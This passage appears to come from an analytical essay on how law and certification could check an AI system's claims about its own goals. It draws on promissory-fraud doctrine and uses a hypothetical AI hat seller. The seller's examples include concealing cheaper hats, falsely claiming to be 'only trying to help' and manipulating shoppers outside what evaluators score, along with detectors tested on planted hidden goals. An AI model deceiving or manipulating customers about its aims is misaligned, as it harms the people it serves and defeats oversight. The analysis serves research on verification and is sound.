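Edgington also complained that the prospectus was misleading about the company's mortgages. Bowen agreed that it gave a false impression of the main mortgage, but he found no proof that the directors had done so dishonestly, so this could not support a claim of deceit. Under a truthfulness standard, evaluators could easily have checked the mortgage by comparing the prospectus with the mortgage deed. To check the claim about the directors' purpose, they would still have needed the evidence about the debts and the meetings, and the cross-examination.

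### Insincere promises

American courts apply similar reasoning to promises under the doctrine of promissory fraud. As Ayres and Klass explain in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach* (2004), a promise obligates the speaker and usually also implies that they intend to keep it. If they don't, that implied statement is false when the promise is made. Ayres and Klass developed this account in their book *Insincere Promises* (2005).

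A broken promise doesn't prove fraud, because the speaker may have meant it and later changed their mind. Ayres and Klass argue that fraud can also occur without a broken promise. In their example, Leona signs a contract with Donald that gives her a year either to buy his land for $100,000 or to pay him $5,000. She has already decided not to buy it and only wants to keep it from a competitor. She keeps her word by paying the $5,000, but Donald would have charged her more if he had known there was no chance of a sale.

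The example depends on the difference between not intending to do something and intending not to do it. An ordinary buyer of such an option may not have decided whether to buy the land, while Leona has decided against it. The difference matters for AI systems that may have no definite intentions. Suppose an AI hat seller promises to tell a shopper when a cheaper hat arrives. It might intend to do so, intend not to, or have no intention either way until the hat arrives. Ayres and Klass, in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (2006), would let people disclaim the usual implication that they intend to perform, but not the minimum implication that they lack an intention not to perform. A seller with no intention either way would meet that minimum.

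### Evidence of intention

Ayres and Klass's proposed rules list the circumstantial evidence that commonly matters in these cases: how soon the promise was broken, whether the speaker prepared to keep it, whether the speaker knew at the time that keeping it was impossible, and whether there were other deceptions or similar broken promises. Motive can also help the defence, since someone who expected to gain by keeping a promise probably meant to keep it.

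Documents can be especially useful evidence. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, describes *Lazar v. Superior Court*, a 1996 California case. A recruit alleged that an employer had promised a secure job and significant pay rises while planning a merger that would eliminate the job, and that the employer's policy limited annual rises to 2% or 3%. The court ruled that these allegations were enough to state a claim of promissory fraud.

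Much of this evidence has an equivalent for an AI system.

| Evidence about a person | Nearest equivalent for an AI hat seller |
|---|---|
| Motive, such as urgent debts | What training rewarded, and what the shop's instructions ask for |
| Documents from the time of the statement | Instructions, training records and any written reasoning |
| Conduct soon afterwards | Logs of what the seller did next |
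| Similar broken promises | Records of thousands of other conversations |
| Answers under cross-examination | Answers to repeated questions in separate conversations |

Some of the evidence about the seller could be better than what the court had about Edgington's directors. The directors issued their prospectus only once, but investigators could repeat a conversation with the seller a thousand times, changing one detail each time.

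Evidence about motive is weaker. The judges could infer the directors' motive from the company's debts because they knew what people with urgent debts usually want. Knowing that training rewarded sales doesn't support such a confident inference about an AI seller. People's good conduct can be ambiguous too. Ayres and Klass note that partly keeping a promise may show sincerity in one case and be a way to delay a lawsuit in another.

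The biggest difference is in self-knowledge. Courts generally assume that people know their own intentions, so anyone who misstates them does so knowingly. Ayres and Klass think courts rely on this assumption too readily, but they also accept that people cannot be mistaken about their own intent. The experiments with fictional characters' preferences suggest that AI systems can be mistaken about what drives their choices. Even if a court established that an AI seller had misstated its goal, the court would need further evidence to call the statement a lie.

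One of the exceptions that Ayres and Klass discuss fits AI sellers well. Someone who makes a promise on another person's behalf can be wrong about what that person intends. If an AI seller says "the shop will refund you within a week", the relevant intention is the shop owner's, and a court can investigate the owner in the usual way. Existing law may therefore be quite useful for an AI system's statements about the intentions of the people it represents.

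People care about a speaker's intention mainly because it helps them predict what the speaker will do. Ayres and Klass would therefore read a statement of intention as also claiming at least a 50% chance that the speaker will follow through, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This would make intentions easier to judge, because a court could consider how often the speaker had kept similar promises.

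Suppose the AI seller says, "I will point out any cheaper hat that suits you." An evaluator could run 1,000 trial sales with such a hat in stock. If the seller mentioned it in only 300, the statement misrepresented the odds, even if this particular shopper did hear about a cheaper hat. A court would still usually require some harm before awarding damages. But intention hardly matters in the evaluator's test, and the evaluator needs a definite act to count, which "I am trying to help you" doesn't specify.

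### Four enforceable substitutes

An institution that can't verify a claim about a goal could enforce something related to it instead. The table compares four possibilities.

| What the institution enforces | What someone checks | Who checks, and with what access | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's commitments about conduct | Whether the system behaved as the developer promised | Customers, auditors or a court, with logs and trial runs | Why it behaved that way, and what it would do in other situations |
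| Disclosure of training and test evidence | Whether the records are complete and accurate | A regulator or outside researchers, with the developer's files | What goal the training produced |
| Certification of how the developer tested self-reports | Whether the method was sound and how often it made mistakes | An independent certifier, with the model, its internal activity and models with planted goals | Whether the method works on goals that nobody planted |
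| Labels that mark self-reports as unverified | Whether the label appears | Anyone who uses the product | Whether the self-report is true |

Commitments about conduct make a company responsible. Evans and colleagues point out that nobody can hold an AI system to account as they would a human employee, so rules about who answers for its falsehoods matter more. They would hold the developer responsible if the system did not reliably aim at the truth, and the business using it responsible if the business's instructions caused the falsehood. The two could also agree in advance how to divide responsibility. A developer could strengthen the earlier promise rule by committing to a rate, such as "the seller will conceal a suitable cheaper hat in fewer than 1% of sales".

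The penalty should reflect how often violations go unpunished. For promissory fraud, Ayres and Klass suggest that victims should be able to claim punitive damages of

$$\text{damages} = \frac{\text{defendant's gain}}{\text{probability of enforcement}}$$

If a shop gains $20 by steering a shopper towards an expensive hat, and shoppers prove one such case in 50, the damages for each proven case would be $1,000. The shop would pay an average of $20 per violation, which removes the profit. Basing damages on the shop's gain would also address one of Joe Collman's objections to *Truthful AI*. He points out that if sanctions depend on how clearly a falsehood departs from the truth, a trivial mistake could cost a company as much as a strategic lie that earned it millions.

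The formula doesn't help with false claims about goals. If nobody can prove such a claim false, the probability of enforcement is close to zero, and the damages grow without limit as that probability approaches zero. A court that applied the formula would ruin the occasional developer whose system was caught, while most others paid nothing.

Disclosure would help courts and researchers find contradictions like the one in *Lazar*. Suppose a seller tells shoppers, "Nobody trained me to favour expensive hats." If the developer's files show that it rewarded the seller for profit margins, the statement is false, and the developer could easily have known that. A disclosure rule would have to specify which records to keep, because a developer that expected to disclose everything might write less down. The files would also be better evidence of what the developer wanted than of the goals the seller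 acquired.

Certifying the testing process comes closer to the goal. In an invented example, a developer tests a detector on 60 sellers with a planted sales target and 60 without one. The detector flags 45 of the first group and 3 of the second, and it doesn't flag the finished product. A certifier could confirm all of this, and also that the developer set the threshold in advance and tested the same model it sells.

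The certifier can't confirm that the detector works as well on natural goals as on planted ones, and what a pass means for a shopper depends on this. Suppose 10% of finished sellers have a hidden aim. If the detector works equally well on both kinds of goal, a seller that passes has about a 2.8% chance of having a hidden aim. If it catches only 20% of natural goals, the chance is about 8.6%. The certifier could issue the same certificate in both cases, so the certificate should describe the tests and their error rates and not declare that the seller has no hidden aim.

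Labels are the easiest option. They could help people understand when a system is talking about itself, which is a condition Evans and colleagues set for self-reports. But people easily ignore labels. Evans and colleagues mention that almost all customers ignore companies' long terms of service, and Collman expects users to adopt software that shortens AI systems' answers and strips out caveats. If a shopper's software removed the word "unverified", the shopper would be no better informed even though the shop had complied with the rule.

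A developer could also use a label as an excuse. If it knew that its AI seller pursued expensive sales, it could let the seller deny this and later point to the label. The minimum implication that Ayres and Klass propose for promises suggests a remedy. A developer could disclaim having verified a self-report, but letting the system make the report would still imply that the developer had no good evidence that it was false. A court could check that against the developer's files.

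### What a certificate leads people to believe

Collman's main worry is that if a system optimised to seem credible to evaluators still gains by misleading people, it may do so in ways that fall outside the standard and that the evaluators don't score. He compares this to training a chess program to win without ever giving checkmate with its queen. Its opponents wouldn't lose any less often, because it would beat them with other pieces.

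A certificate for factual accuracy could stop the hat seller from making up claims about UV protection without reducing its incentive to sell expensive hats. The seller could still flatter shoppers, tell them stories about sunburn, or assure them that it only wants to help. Claims about its motives would be especially useful to it because the factual tests would not cover them.

A certificate could also make people trust those claims more. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each hear a different seller say "I am only trying to help you", and the claim is false in 100 cases. If 30% of shoppers believe it, whether or not it is true, the false claims mislead about 30 people. If the sellers then earn certificates by answering 10,000 factual questions accurately, and 90% of shoppers believe them as a result, the false claims mislead about 90. More people are misled even though the sellers are no less honest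 and every certificate is accurate.

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how far trust spreads in this way. Collman expects near-term standards to do more harm than good, but he concedes he has shown only that they could. If subtle manipulation already worked better than lying, systems would use it with or without a standard. But if obvious lies are quicker, he thinks a standard could make matters worse, because without one systems would tell those lies and users would learn to be wary. He also thinks a standard might help, because people who meet systems that are scrupulous about facts but manipulative in other ways might learn not to treat accuracy as a sign of good faith.

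Evans and colleagues had already partly answered this worry. They hope users can learn how evaluators judge different kinds of statements, and they suggest evaluators could change their methods if users do not. It is plausible that users would learn a distinction they encounter often, such as the one between a seller's factual claims and its opinions. This is less plausible for claims about goals, because people learn mainly by finding out when they were wrong. A shopper who gets sunburnt may realize that a seller's claim about UV light was false, but may never find out that a claim about the seller's motives was false.

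Certifiers would therefore have to do some of the teaching. They could certify a system as "accurate about products" rather than "truthful", which seems to cover everything the system says. Collman would go further and let users experience a standard's failures where no harm results. For example, a certifier could demonstrate two AI sellers that had both passed its factual tests, and secretly instruct one to favour expensive hats. Users would hear both give the same assurance and then learn which one had the instructions. This would probably be more memorable than a label, though a company that sells certificates would have little reason to advertise what its certificates don't cover.

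### Rules and reporting in 2026

The American procurement rules in Vought's memo and the Department of Energy's version of it mainly concern accuracy and do not address a system's goals.

The European Union's rules for the most advanced models focus more on behaviour. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk". The code's Transparency chapter is for all providers of general-purpose models. It includes a standard form for documenting a model, so it is partly a disclosure rule.

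The final code identifies four systemic risks, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, cyber attacks, and manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. An appendix lists possible sources of these risks. Another law firm, BCLP, says the sources include capabilities, such as the ability to evade human oversight, and propensities, such as lawlessness, unreliable performance and "misalignment with human intent".

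Asking whether a model has that last propensity is close to asking about its goals. But the question is for the developer, who can investigate it by studying the model's behavior and measuring its internals, without relying on what the model says about itself. A developer that did ask the model would still need some way to check the answer.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers do not have to follow the code and may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. From 2 August 2026, according to the same overview, the Commission can enforce the rules by requesting information, seeking access to models or recalling them. Access could matter a great deal for claims about goals, because an outsider who can run a model and examine its internal activity can test much more than one who only reads the developer's documents. Developers must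 also report serious incidents. BCLP gives limits of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Those reports would reveal harmful conduct after it happened, but not necessarily the aim behind it.

Developers' system cards cover more kinds of honesty than the procurement rules do. Anthropic's cards report factual accuracy, misplaced confidence and whether a model discloses flaws in its code. They have also touched on self-reports, as when Anthropic described Mythos 5 asking for its self-reports to be verified. Outside evaluators have mostly compared models' statements with records of their behavior, as AISI did when it asked models about their cheating.

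A developer could add evidence about stated goals to a system card without waiting for a new rule. It could publish the finished model's answers to questions about its goals. It could also report how often the same questions and detectors had exposed goals planted in copies of that model, and how often they had produced false alarms. Outside evaluators with access to the model could then repeat the tests using planted goals they had not revealed to the developer.
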